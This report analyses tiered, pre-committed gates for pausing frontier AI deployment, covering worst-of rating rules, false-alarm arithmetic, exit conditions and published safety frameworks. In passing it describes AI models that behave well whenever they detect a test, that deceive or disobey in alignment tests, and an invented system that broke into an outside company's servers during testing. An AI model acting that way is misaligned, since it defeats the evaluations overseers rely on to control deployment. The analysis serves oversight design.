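# Tiered, pre-committed gates for pausing frontier AI deployment

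## What a tiered gate is and what a full rule must specify

A tiered gate is a rule for deciding whether a powerful AI system may go into use. Assessors rate the system on several separate measures of danger and take the worst rating as its overall level. Each level has an action that the rule's makers committed to before anyone knew the result, from ordinary release at the lowest level to a pause at the highest. A pause is temporary and can cover public release, use inside the company that built the system, or further training. Companies and legislators have adopted parts of this scheme since 2023, but none of them appears to use all of it.

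The rule applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer expert-level science questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Dangerous new abilities are likely to appear in them first.

### A worked ladder

This example uses an invented rule with five indicators. An indicator is anything people measure or judge about a system or its surroundings, such as a score on a hacking test or a count of security breaches. Assessors rate each indicator from 0 (no particular concern) to 3 (an uncontrolled danger). Here are one system's ratings.

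| Indicator | What assessors look at | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability (r1) | How well the system finds and exploits flaws in software | 2 |
| Biological capability (r2) | How much it would help someone make a biological weapon | 1 |
| Ability to automate AI research (r3) | How much of a researcher's work it can do alone | 1 |
| Misbehaviour in alignment tests (r4) | How often it deceives or disobeys in tests of whether it does what its developers intend | 0 |
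| Security and incidents (r5) | How well the developer guards it, and what has already gone wrong | 1 |

The overall level L is the highest of the five:

L = max(r1, r2, r3, r4, r5)

| Overall level | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Release |
| 1 | Release with monitoring |
| 2 | Restricted access only |
| 3 | Pause |

For this system, L = max(2, 1, 1, 0, 1) = 2, so the developer may offer it only to a vetted group, such as firms that defend computer networks. The average of the five ratings is 1, which would have allowed general release with monitoring. The worst-of rule uses the highest rating instead of the average because a spotless record in alignment tests does not reduce a system's ability to hack.

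Suppose staff discover a month later that the system got into an outside company's servers during a test. The rating for security and incidents rises to 3, which raises L to 3, and the developer must pause even though nobody has retested anything else. Improvements lower the level more slowly. If better safeguards bring the biological rating down from 1 to 0, L stays the same.

A tier is an overall level together with its action. A gate is a decision point, such as the start of internal use or public release, that a system may pass only if its tier allows. A gate can fail by stopping an acceptable system (a false alarm) or by letting an unacceptable one through (a missed danger). Taking the maximum leads to fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, since a single mistaken 3 is enough to stop everything.

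### From if-then commitments to published frameworks

The simplest precursor of the tiered gate is the if-then commitment, which has one indicator and one response. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on early versions of the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defined it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under his definition, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are.

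His worked example concerned weapons of mass destruction. Capability X, the "tripwire", was the ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance (he suggested more than 10 percent) of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Mitigations Y required the developer to deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do this should not even keep the model. The commitment was attractive partly because people who disagreed about AI could all sign it. Those who expected the capability soon would get safeguards soon, and those who thought it remote would be agreeing to little more than some tests.

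The tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do at a given task. The ideal evaluation for the weapons case, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Karnofsky listed substitutes from most to least realistic: laboratory work on a harmless stand-in, automated questions drawn from conversations between novices and human experts, and plain question sets, which were the usual method when he wrote. Answering a question set is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be near it.

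Companies have written commitments of this kind into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These policies typically set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and to withhold or abandon any model whose risks they could not bring below their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Nine of them set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

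Tiers have also begun to appear in law. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR's comparison also covers, commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set their thresholds, which may have several tiers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of developers' frameworks. At the time, the tiers attached to these commitments had little in common. OpenAI used two levels, for example, and the chipmaker NVIDIA used five. There was also no established way for outsiders to check a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable before release. A tiered gate goes further than a set of separate if-then commitments because it combines all the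 readings into one level, which determines the decision.

### Risk before and after safeguards

The rule must specify whether a rating describes the model with or without its safeguards, or the rating is ambiguous. Risk managers call the danger before safeguards inherent risk and the danger that remains after them residual risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, frameworks commonly call for an evaluation of capabilities before mitigation, followed by either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. To assess their models without safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic both undertook, in the policies METR compared, to test versions with refusals largely removed, since an attacker might remove them too.

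Whether a gate uses a model's rating before or after safeguards can decide whether the model is deployed. A model might rate 3 on biology without safeguards and 1 behind filters that block nearly every dangerous request. If the gate uses the first rating, the model stays paused however good the filters become, and the developer has little reason to build them. If it uses the second, the model is deployed with monitoring, and public safety depends on the filters.

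Monitoring and restricted access are safeguards, but they are also the actions the ladder prescribes at levels 1 and 2. If a developer could count them in the rating, it could lower a 1 to a 0 by promising monitoring, and then have no obligation to monitor. The system should therefore be rated with only its built-in protections, such as refusal training and filters, and monitoring and access limits should be treated as actions that the rating triggers.

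*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of measurable signal. A key risk indicator is a proxy for a danger, such as a model's performance on certain tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the mitigations work, such as the number of customer exchanges each month in which someone gets past the model's refusals. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. Once the model reaches the risk threshold, the developer must meet the matching control threshold or pause development until it can.

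Each pair is linked by a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that the developer, or preferably a regulator, has decided to accept. Any two of the three quantities determine the third. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must hold its security at level 3 on a scale of protection against theft, to keep the yearly risk of around $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. They concede that present methods can hardly establish a link that exact. The pairing is still useful without exact numbers, and it reveals a weakness in the simple ladder. Security is largely a control, but a plain maximum treats it as another danger, so a developer with poor security and a harmless model would score a 3 and have to pause. The paired scheme requires strong security only when the model is worth stealing. A tiered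 rule can do the same by giving security a 3 only where protection falls short of what the other four ratings require.

### The nine parts of a complete rule

Even with that settled, nobody could use the ladder as it stands. A complete rule needs indicators, cut-points between the ratings, a test schedule, a combining rule, actions, a named person or body to read the result, an exit condition, an amendment procedure and a penalty. METR's draft policy template has headings for several of these, including thresholds, the evaluation process, halting, updates and accountability.

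Taking the maximum over five indicators does not protect against a sixth danger that is not on the list. The list cannot grow without limit, though, and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes four tests for what belongs on it. There should be a plausible route from the capability to harm. The safeguards should be hard enough to need advance preparation. The potential damage should be very large, with either a real possibility of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. Karnofsky's candidates include biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research.

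Cut-points define the test results at which a rating changes, for example from 1 to 2. Without them, two honest assessors can rate the same result differently, and a less honest one can pick whichever rating opens the gate. Karnofsky found the companies' own wording similarly vague. One threshold depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance". He proposed attaching a "limit eval" to each tripwire. This is the hardest relevant test that is feasible to run, such as having the model talk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. If a model passes, no feasible test is left that could offer reassurance, so the developer should act as if the danger were present. Cheaper tests then need cut-points low enough to close the gate before a model reaches the tripwire.

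Without a test schedule, the rating becomes outdated. Developers keep improving a model after its main training with new tools and further tuning, so a rating of 1 given in the spring may describe a system that no longer exists by the autumn. Campos and colleagues therefore want tests to be triggered both by growth in the computing power used for training and by the passage of time. Some companies had adopted something similar by late 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements.

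Published frameworks give the least guidance on the combining rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's safety body, compares thresholds based on computing power, estimated risk, capability and harmful outcomes, but leaves open how a developer might use them together. If a company has ratings of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1 and no rule for combining them, one person can argue for the average and another for the maximum, and the company may well choose between them based on its launch date.

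A full rule must specify definite actions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which leaves the decision as open as it was before testing. It is just as important to specify whether a pause covers internal use and training as well as public release. Pausing public release doesn't stop staff from using the system inside the company, and a model that is dangerous to train is dangerous even if it has no customers.

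A full rule must also name who judges whether a threshold has been crossed. Otherwise, the job tends to fall to the executive responsible for the launch. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the frameworks who held the final decision or a veto. Campos and colleagues recommend the usual arrangement in other industries, in which managers make risk decisions, a separate chief risk officer challenges them, and a board oversees both. They also recommend that independent outsiders vet the test protocols and run their own evaluations.

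A pause without an exit condition may last indefinitely because no evidence would count as enough, or it may end when commercial pressure peaks. An exit condition specifies beforehand what the developer must show, whether a fresh set of ratings, a repaired safeguard that has survived attack, or a full safety case. On the ladder, meeting the exit condition does not have to lead to release. If the developer in the earlier example fixes the security failure and that rating returns to 1, the cyber rating of 2 becomes the worst, and the system goes back to restricted access.

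All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, which are necessary because tests become outdated and new dangers appear. But a developer that can amend its framework at will can move a cut-point from 60 to 70 percent the week its model scores 65. Requiring a log of changes with reasons, and barring new cut-points from applying to a system already under test, would largely prevent this. The same procedure has to cover any escape clause. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer allowed that a company might drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. Any such exception needs to be in the text from the start, because otherwise a company under pressure will write its own.

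Without a penalty, the other eight parts are a statement of intent. California's law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Fining companies for breaking their own published promises also makes violations hardest to prove against the company that promises least, in the vaguest words.

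Whether a rule with all nine parts is worth adopting depends first on whether it is workable, meaning that assessors can produce meaningful ratings in time for the decision and that a company will obey a 3 when it gets one. It also depends on whether the rule can be gamed, since a developer, or a model that can tell when it is being tested, might lower a rating without reducing the danger. Finally, it depends on how much is lost when the gate closes on acceptable systems, which holds back useful work and gives competitors time.

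## The arithmetic of acting on the worst reading

Probability theory gives a first estimate of how often a worst-of gate would close on acceptable systems and how often it would stay open for dangerous ones. For simplicity, suppose each indicator either raises an alarm, meaning a rating high enough to close the gate, or does not. The error rates below are illustrative unless attributed to a source, and real AI tests may err far more often.

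### How the two kinds of error add up

Let a be the chance that one indicator raises an alarm on an acceptable system. It stays quiet with probability 1 − a. If n indicators err independently of one another, they all stay quiet with probability (1 − a)^n, and a worst-of gate opens only in that case. Its false-alarm rate is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^n

If five independent indicators each give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 percent. With ten indicators, it is 40.1 percent. A developer that adds indicators to cover more dangers will therefore get more false alarms, even if each new test is as good as the old ones. In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose a gate for business uses of AI in which every metric must pass. They concede that rejections grow with the number of metrics, and they recommend gating only on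 metrics tied to a material harm.

Stricter individual tests would also reduce false alarms. To hold the overall false-alarm rate for five indicators to 5 percent, the Šidák correction allows each a rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1 percent. The cruder Bonferroni correction divides 5 percent by five and gives almost the same figure. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) notes that the Šidák level relies on independent errors, while Bonferroni holds however the errors are related. With either correction, the higher cut-points that reduce false alarms also miss more of the dangerous systems.

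Acting on the worst reading makes missed dangers less likely as indicators are added. If each of n indicators independently misses a dangerous system with probability m, the gate stays open only when all of them miss, which has probability m^n. Five tests that each miss half of dangerous systems would together miss 0.5^5, or 3.1 percent, and catch the other 96.9 percent.

That figure assumes that every indicator can register the danger. On the ladder described earlier, most of them can't, because a biology test doesn't measure hacking ability. If only one of the five can register the danger, the gate stays open with probability 0.5 × 0.95^4, or 40.7 percent. The gate then catches the danger 59.3 percent of the time, and the 9.3 points above 50 come from false alarms on the other four indicators.

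### A comparison worked through

Suppose 1,000 systems are up for a decision and 20 (2 percent) are dangerous. Each indicator flags a dangerous system half the time and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of acceptable ones. A worst-of rule closes the gate on any alarm. A two-of-five rule closes it only if at least two of the five indicators raise an alarm, so its false-alarm rate excludes cases with exactly one alarm and equals 1 − 0.95^5 − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4.

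| | Worst-of | Two of five |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems caught, of 20 | 19.4 (96.9%) | 16.3 (81.3%) |
| Acceptable systems stopped, of 980 | 221.7 (22.6%) | 22.1 (2.3%) |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | 42% |

The worst-of rule catches about three more dangerous systems and stops about 200 more acceptable ones, so it is better only if a missed danger costs more than about 64 false pauses. If a missed danger cost $100 billion, the scale of the catastrophes Karnofsky discusses, the rule would be better whenever a false pause cost less than about $1.6 billion. Most missed systems would presumably do less damage, which lowers the $1.6 billion threshold.

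The ratio of 64 is sensitive to the inputs. It falls to about 12 if 10 percent of systems are dangerous instead of 2 percent. It falls to about 20 if each danger shows on only one indicator, because a two-of-five rule then closes the gate only when another indicator gives a false alarm. The rule would catch 10 percent of such systems, and even a perfect cyber test would raise that to only 18.5 percent.

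Hospital wards face the same trade-off between missed complications and false alarms. The British NEWS2 chart, as *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* describes it, scores each vital sign from 0 to 3 and recommends set responses at set scores, from more frequent checks to calling in critical-care staff. On the surgical wards in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, alarms on any single vital sign came in the 24 hours before 13 of 15 complications, but there were two such alarms per patient per day and 83.6 percent were false. Alarms on a summed score of 5 caught only 27 percent of complications, with 0.1 alarms per patient per day, of which 54 percent were false. Fifteen complications is a small sample, and nurses took the readings for the summed score by hand, so the two methods may also have differed in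 the frequency of readings.

A ward can also combine the two, using a summed score plus a trigger for any single reading of 3. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, adding that trigger on a 24-bed ward produced about 14 more alarms every ten days or so, of which 13 were false and one was a true event. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends judging such systems partly by the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one true case, since false alerts tire staff and use up resources. By that measure, the worst-of gate in the example requires about 12 investigations for each dangerous system it finds, and the two-of-five gate requires between two and three. Thirteen false pauses of a frontier model would be more disruptive than 13 extra bedside checks, which is a reason to respond to a lone alarm first with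 a fast retest where the danger allows it.

### What each combining rule hides

As the ladder showed, an average lets good scores offset a dangerous one. Weighted scores have the same defect. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes a deployment score that adds up four measures of fairness and stability, with weights that sum to one. With equal weights, a system that fails one measure completely and is perfect on the rest scores 0.75.

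Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compared a weighted score with a worst-of rule, under which every check must pass, on 174 constructed cases in which an AI coding agent proposes to change a file. With its example settings, the score let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. After tuning in hindsight, it matched the worst-of rule on every case. Zabolotnii proves that when signals are either on or off and each can occur alone, the two rules agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Otherwise the signal with the smallest weight can fire by itself without reaching the threshold. A weighted score that never misses a lone signal therefore makes the same decisions as a worst-of rule.

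Judging improvements by their effect on the average can also lead to choosing the wrong ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models AI audits that vary in whom the auditor answers to, how different the auditor is from the audited system, and what evidence is available. From a low grade on all three, raising the first to the top grade improved average detection by 5.8 points and raising the second improved it by 19.2, but neither changed detection of the hardest class of fault, which is the class an adversary would use. Only better evidence improved detection of that class, by 17.4 points.

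A setting labelled "worst case" may still involve averaging. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a setting that takes a model's worst response to each test item, then averages their scores across a group of items, so one disastrous answer among fifty safe ones would barely change the result.

Another problem with weights is that someone has to choose them, and the choice can change which system ranks higher. In a bank pilot that Ali and colleagues report, two language models drafting credit memos scored 2.45 and 2.59 with equal weights. Giving more weight to accuracy to the source documents changed the scores to 2.62 and 2.37, which reversed the order. Ali and colleagues use the weighted index only to rank systems, never for the gate itself.

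The case for averaging is strongest when the measurements are noisy. Under the European Union's Water Framework Directive, countries classify lakes and rivers on several biological indicators, and official guidance recommends using the worst result, the "one out, all out" rule. In *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 sets of readings for each of ten Polish lakes with five indicators. Taking the worst result erred towards ratings that were too strict, while averaging more often produced ratings that were too lenient. The total number of errors did not differ significantly between the rules, but it rose with measurement noise only when the worst result was used. An error here meant a different class from the one the same rule gave to the original data, so the simulation measures how stable each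 rule is and can't show which one describes the lake correctly.

They also tried dropping the noisiest indicator, which made over-strict ratings rarer, but that indicator may be the one tracking the most vulnerable part of the lake. Moe and colleagues warn that people can manipulate weights to get the result they want.

Worst-of also loses information, because it ignores how many warnings there are. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give the same overall level as 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification* (Ellis, 2007), a report for England's Environment Agency, shows how much evidence this can discard. In its example, four indicators support the same conclusion about a lake with 51, 85, 92 and 90 percent confidence, all below the usual 95 percent. Ellis converts each to a standard score (its distance from the middle of a bell curve),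 adds the four scores, divides by the square root of four and converts the result back to a pooled confidence of 97 percent.

Pooling of this kind suits indicators that respond to the same underlying pressure, whereas worst-of suits indicators that respond to different ones. The British officials whose discussions Ellis reports chose worst-of because their indicators nearly always differed to some extent. Setting each rule's cut-points so that it stops 5 percent of acceptable systems allows a numerical comparison. The comparison assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and that a faint danger shifts a score by 1.645 standard deviations and a strong one by 3. A single test with 5 percent false alarms would catch the faint danger half the time.

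| Rule, at 5% false alarms | Faint danger on all five indicators | Faint danger on one | Strong danger on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of | 76% caught | 28% | 76% |
| Two of five | 90% | 17% | 26% |
| Average | 98% | 18% | 38% |

For a general danger that shows weakly in every field, worst-of is the weakest of the three rules. For a strong danger in one field, it catches twice as many systems as averaging and about three times as many as two-of-five. Hacking and help with biological weapons are dangers of the second kind, which is a reason to use worst-of across fields. Within a field, it is better to pool several tests of the same ability into one rating. A rule could also raise the overall level when three or more indicators reach 1, though this would cause some more false alarms.

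*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists as unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable. Established risk management sometimes accepts one risk because risk has been reduced at least as much elsewhere. This trade-off is easier to defend when the same people bear both risks.

The worst-of rule also requires each level to represent roughly the same risk on every indicator. If a 2 on cyber capability represents far less expected harm than a 2 on biology, the cyber test will keep setting the overall level and the gate will close for the lesser danger. Moe and colleagues put their indicators on a common scale because the band that counted as "good" was narrower for some than for others. But a common scale doesn't make the harms behind the numbers comparable, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that economic damage,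 physical injury and loss of rights have a common measure.

Water News Europe reports that river basin organisations objected to "one out, all out" because it hides partial progress, since a river can improve on most measures and keep the same class. A developer's overall level on the ladder could likewise stay the same while most of its ratings improve, so the individual ratings should be published alongside the overall level. The rule's strictness also doesn't guarantee safety. *The problem of water body status misclassification*, which studied Polish waters under this rule, found that 22 to 52 percent of those rated good had at least an even chance of being in the wrong class. No rule for combining indicators can make up for a missing one. When a second AI model wrote 124 new cases for Zabolotnii without seeing the rules, the all-must-pass rule and the tuned score both let through 35 of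 79 bad actions, because neither system had an indicator for them.

### When indicators err together

The formulas so far assume independent errors, which is optimistic. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed set of layered safeguards for generative AI, treats independence as something engineers must work for, because layers that share training data, base models or infrastructure tend to fail together. Tests written by one team, or run on a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, could also fail together.

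A simple model shows what this does. With probability c, some common cause makes all five indicators give the same answer, right or wrong. Otherwise they err independently. The two error rates become

false alarms = c × a + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − a)^5]

missed dangers = c × m + (1 − c) × m^5

With c at 20 percent and the earlier inputs, false alarms fall from 22.6 to 19.1 percent, while missed dangers rise from 3.1 to 12.5 percent. When c is 100 percent, five indicators give the same result as one, with 5 percent false alarms and half of all dangers missed. Negative correlation has much less effect. Even if no system triggered more than one false alarm, the false alarm rate would be 25 percent, the sum of the five individual rates.

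A developer that assumes independence will therefore slightly overestimate how often its gate raises false alarms and badly underestimate how often it misses dangers. The break-even of 64 false pauses doesn't change in this model, because worst-of and two-of-five give the same result whenever the common cause is at work. Both rules lose the same protection, and changing the combining rule won't restore it. *SAGE* treats the rate of joint misses as something to measure. For a tiered gate, that would mean planting known dangers and counting how often all the indicators miss them. Using different kinds of indicators, such as incident counts alongside capability tests, should also reduce the number of shared causes of failure.

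### Repeated tests and the way out of a pause

A gate that tests a system every two months runs six times a year. An acceptable system passes one round of the five-indicator worst-of gate with probability 77.4 percent and all six rounds with probability 0.774^6, or 21.5 percent, so it has a 78.5 percent chance of at least one false alarm in the year. Under the two-of-five rule, that chance is 13 percent.

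Holding the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5 percent under worst-of means that each of the 30 readings can give one only about 0.17 percent of the time, and cut-points that lenient would miss a great deal. Leong had the same problem with a monitor that checks a stream of scores continuously, where a 5 percent error rate at each check doesn't guarantee a low error rate over a long run. Leong ran the procedure on 50 streams in which nothing had changed, recorded the largest reading from each, and set the alarm near the top of those readings. The equivalent for a tiered gate would be to run a full year's tests on models known to be acceptable. But there are few frontier models to calibrate on, and it may be hard to be confident that a particular one is acceptable.

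The exit condition determines how long each error lasts. Suppose the developer must show two clear rounds in a row, and a round is clear with probability q. The expected number of rounds is

(1 + q) / q²

because each alarm sends the count back to zero. For an acceptable system, with q at 77.4 percent, this comes to about three rounds. At two-month intervals the pause lasts about six months, for a system that was acceptable all along. Over the long run such a system would alternate between release and false pauses, and spend about 40 percent of its time paused. Weekly retests during a pause would shorten the wait to about three weeks, if the tests can run that fast.

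Requiring two clear rounds makes it harder for a dangerous system to be released by luck. If only one indicator can register the danger, the system has a 40.7 percent chance of a clear round and a 16.6 percent chance of two in a row at the first attempt. But with unlimited retests, it will pass after eight or nine rounds on average, even if nothing has been fixed. Almost any system will eventually be released if the exit condition consists only of tests. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts, or require the developer to explain the original alarm or repair its cause.

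Persistent errors have the opposite effect. If a faulty test item caused the false alarm, an acceptable system may fail every retest and never be released. The exit condition therefore needs a way to challenge the test, with someone other than the developer deciding whether the challenge succeeds.

### Acting on a confidence bound

Every test score is an estimate. Suppose a model solves 15 of 100 hacking tasks and the cut-point for a higher rating is 20 percent. The point estimate of 15 percent is below the cut-point, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 9 to 23 percent. The test therefore hasn't shown that the model's true rate is below 20 percent. With 60 successes in 400 tasks, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 12 to 19 percent, all below the cut-point, which mostly removes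 the doubt.

Ellis distinguishes three rules for handling this uncertainty. A fail-safe rule passes a system only if the whole interval is on the safe side. A face-value rule uses only the point estimate. A benefit-of-doubt rule passes the system unless the whole interval is on the dangerous side. On the 100-task test, the model passes if it solves at most 12 tasks under the fail-safe rule, 19 under the face-value rule, and 27 under the benefit-of-doubt rule.

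A fail-safe rule places the burden of uncertainty on the developer and its customers, who lose the use of systems that were probably acceptable, while benefit of doubt places it on everyone exposed to the danger. The British water officials generally accepted benefit of doubt. One argument for it was that the regulator takes the samples, so polluters should not be penalised for its sampling errors. Frontier developers mostly run their own tests, so in their case the same argument favours a fail-safe rule. Benefit of doubt would also reward a developer for testing as little as possible. The officials noticed that a modest monitoring programme might never prove a site unsatisfactory, however bad it was. A fail-safe rule gives the developer a reason to run larger tests, because more data narrows the interval.

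Recent proposals for AI gates lean towards the fail-safe stance. Saparning's *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would approve a system only if the lowest of its five safety scores reaches the threshold. In safety-critical uses, the lower confidence bound of each score must reach it too. The paper would allow weighted scores for low-risk administrative uses. Ali and colleagues set two thresholds for each metric, one for minimum acceptability and one for unrestricted use, and also judge each result by the cautious bound of its interval. If the interval straddles both thresholds, the right response is to collect more samples. In their bank pilot, for example, one model missed unrestricted use because it scored 80 percent on a metric where it had to exceed 80, a distinction they call meaningless without an interval.

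A confidence interval covers only the random variation from sampling tasks. It doesn't allow for testers who failed to bring out the model's full ability, later improvements to the model, or safeguards that users get around. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin to cover these possibilities, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with each indicator that is read cautiously. Suppose a model's true success rate is 12 percent on each of five 100-task tests, below a cut-point of 20 percent. A fail-safe rule passes it on any one test about 58 percent of the time, but on all five only about 6 percent of the time. With 400 tasks per test, it passes all five about 96 percent of the time. A worst-of gate that acts on the cautious bound therefore works only with large tests, which are hardest to build for dangers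 that take experts days to assess.

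## Schemes that combine ratings, in force and proposed

Several published schemes have most of the parts of a complete rule. OpenAI and Meta each have a framework, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, wrote one with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Three proposals also combine several readings. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts systems into tiers that determine who may use them. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI models inside the companies forecast disasters. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sets out warning levels.

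| Scheme | Indicators | Levels | Combining rule | Strictest action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; autonomy | Low, medium, high, critical | Highest category | Stop further development | OpenAI's leadership; the board can overrule it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | Separate threshold for each category | Halt further development | OpenAI's leadership; a board committee oversees it |
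| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Seven areas of risk | Green, yellow, red | Separate zone for each area | Suspend development or deployment | The developer |
| Meta, 2025 | Cyber; chemical and biological | Moderate, high, critical | Several conditions within a scenario; any one scenario is enough | Stop development | Meta's leadership |
| Toh and Jain | Capability; autonomy; field of use; purpose and safety record | Tiers 1 to 3 | Highest axis | Vetted access only, with a ban above a separate ceiling | An independent evaluation body |
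| Abaluck | Forecast probabilities of disasters | Thresholds left open | Possibly the highest probability | Pause development | A government agency or its contractor |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Seven kinds of behaviour | 0 to 5 | A mixture of counts and combinations | None attached | Not specified |

### OpenAI and Shanghai: overall scores and separate zones

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, was close to the ladder described earlier. OpenAI scored each model in the four categories before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if all of those scores were high or lower. This was a worst-of rule, because one category could stop a release. OpenAI's scorecards also reported the highest category score as the overall score. GPT-4o, for example, scored medium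 overall in 2024 because it scored borderline medium in persuasion and low in the other three categories.

The second version, from April 2025, dropped the two lower levels and the overall score. It also removed persuasion from the list of categories and replaced autonomy with a narrower category, AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any category needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level. The rating now describes what the model can do, and the safeguards are assessed in a separate review.

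Even after OpenAI dropped the overall score, one failing category still blocks a release if every category needs adequate safeguards, as it would under a worst-of rule. The change matters at the middle levels, where a single overall score prescribes the same response whatever the danger. With separate thresholds, OpenAI can respond to a High in cyber by vetting users and to a High in biology by filtering answers. But the rule no longer accounts for a model that falls just short of High in all three categories.

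In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September post that rated its Astra model Critical in cyber, still linked to the 2025 text, and the company's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes protections at three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release.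 Gates would fit naturally at these stages, but the post gives no new rule for combining ratings.

For each area of risk, the Shanghai framework, first published in July 2025, sets a red line at what it defines as intolerable danger and a lower yellow line as an early warning. A model under both lines is in the green zone, where the developer may deploy it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

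In tests of mid-2025 models published with the framework, no model crossed a red line. All stayed green for hacking and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and strategic deception, with some reasoning models in yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the testers couldn't rule out yellow for most models, so this result, unlike the others, reflects a failure to show safety.

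The framework doesn't combine the zones into an overall level, but if it had used the worst zone, persuasion alone would have put most of the tested models in yellow. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories three months earlier. Two organisations could therefore test the same model, agree on every result and still give it different overall levels because their lists of indicators differ.

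### Taking the highest of several readings

Toh and Jain rate a system on four axes: capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record. They apply the worst-of rule, so the system's tier is the highest that any axis indicates. Tier 1 systems are for learning, and anyone may use them anonymously. Tier 2 systems are for research and development and require registration and identity checks, which tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems and those with the most consequential uses. Only vetted organisations may use them, and the operator records their use.

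Autonomy has its own scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even when its test scores indicate Tier 2. A declared purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so a developer cannot get a lower tier by calling the product educational. If the developer has not yet shown that the safeguards work, the evaluation body can place the system one tier higher until the developer provides that evidence, which resembles the fail-safe treatment of uncertain scores.

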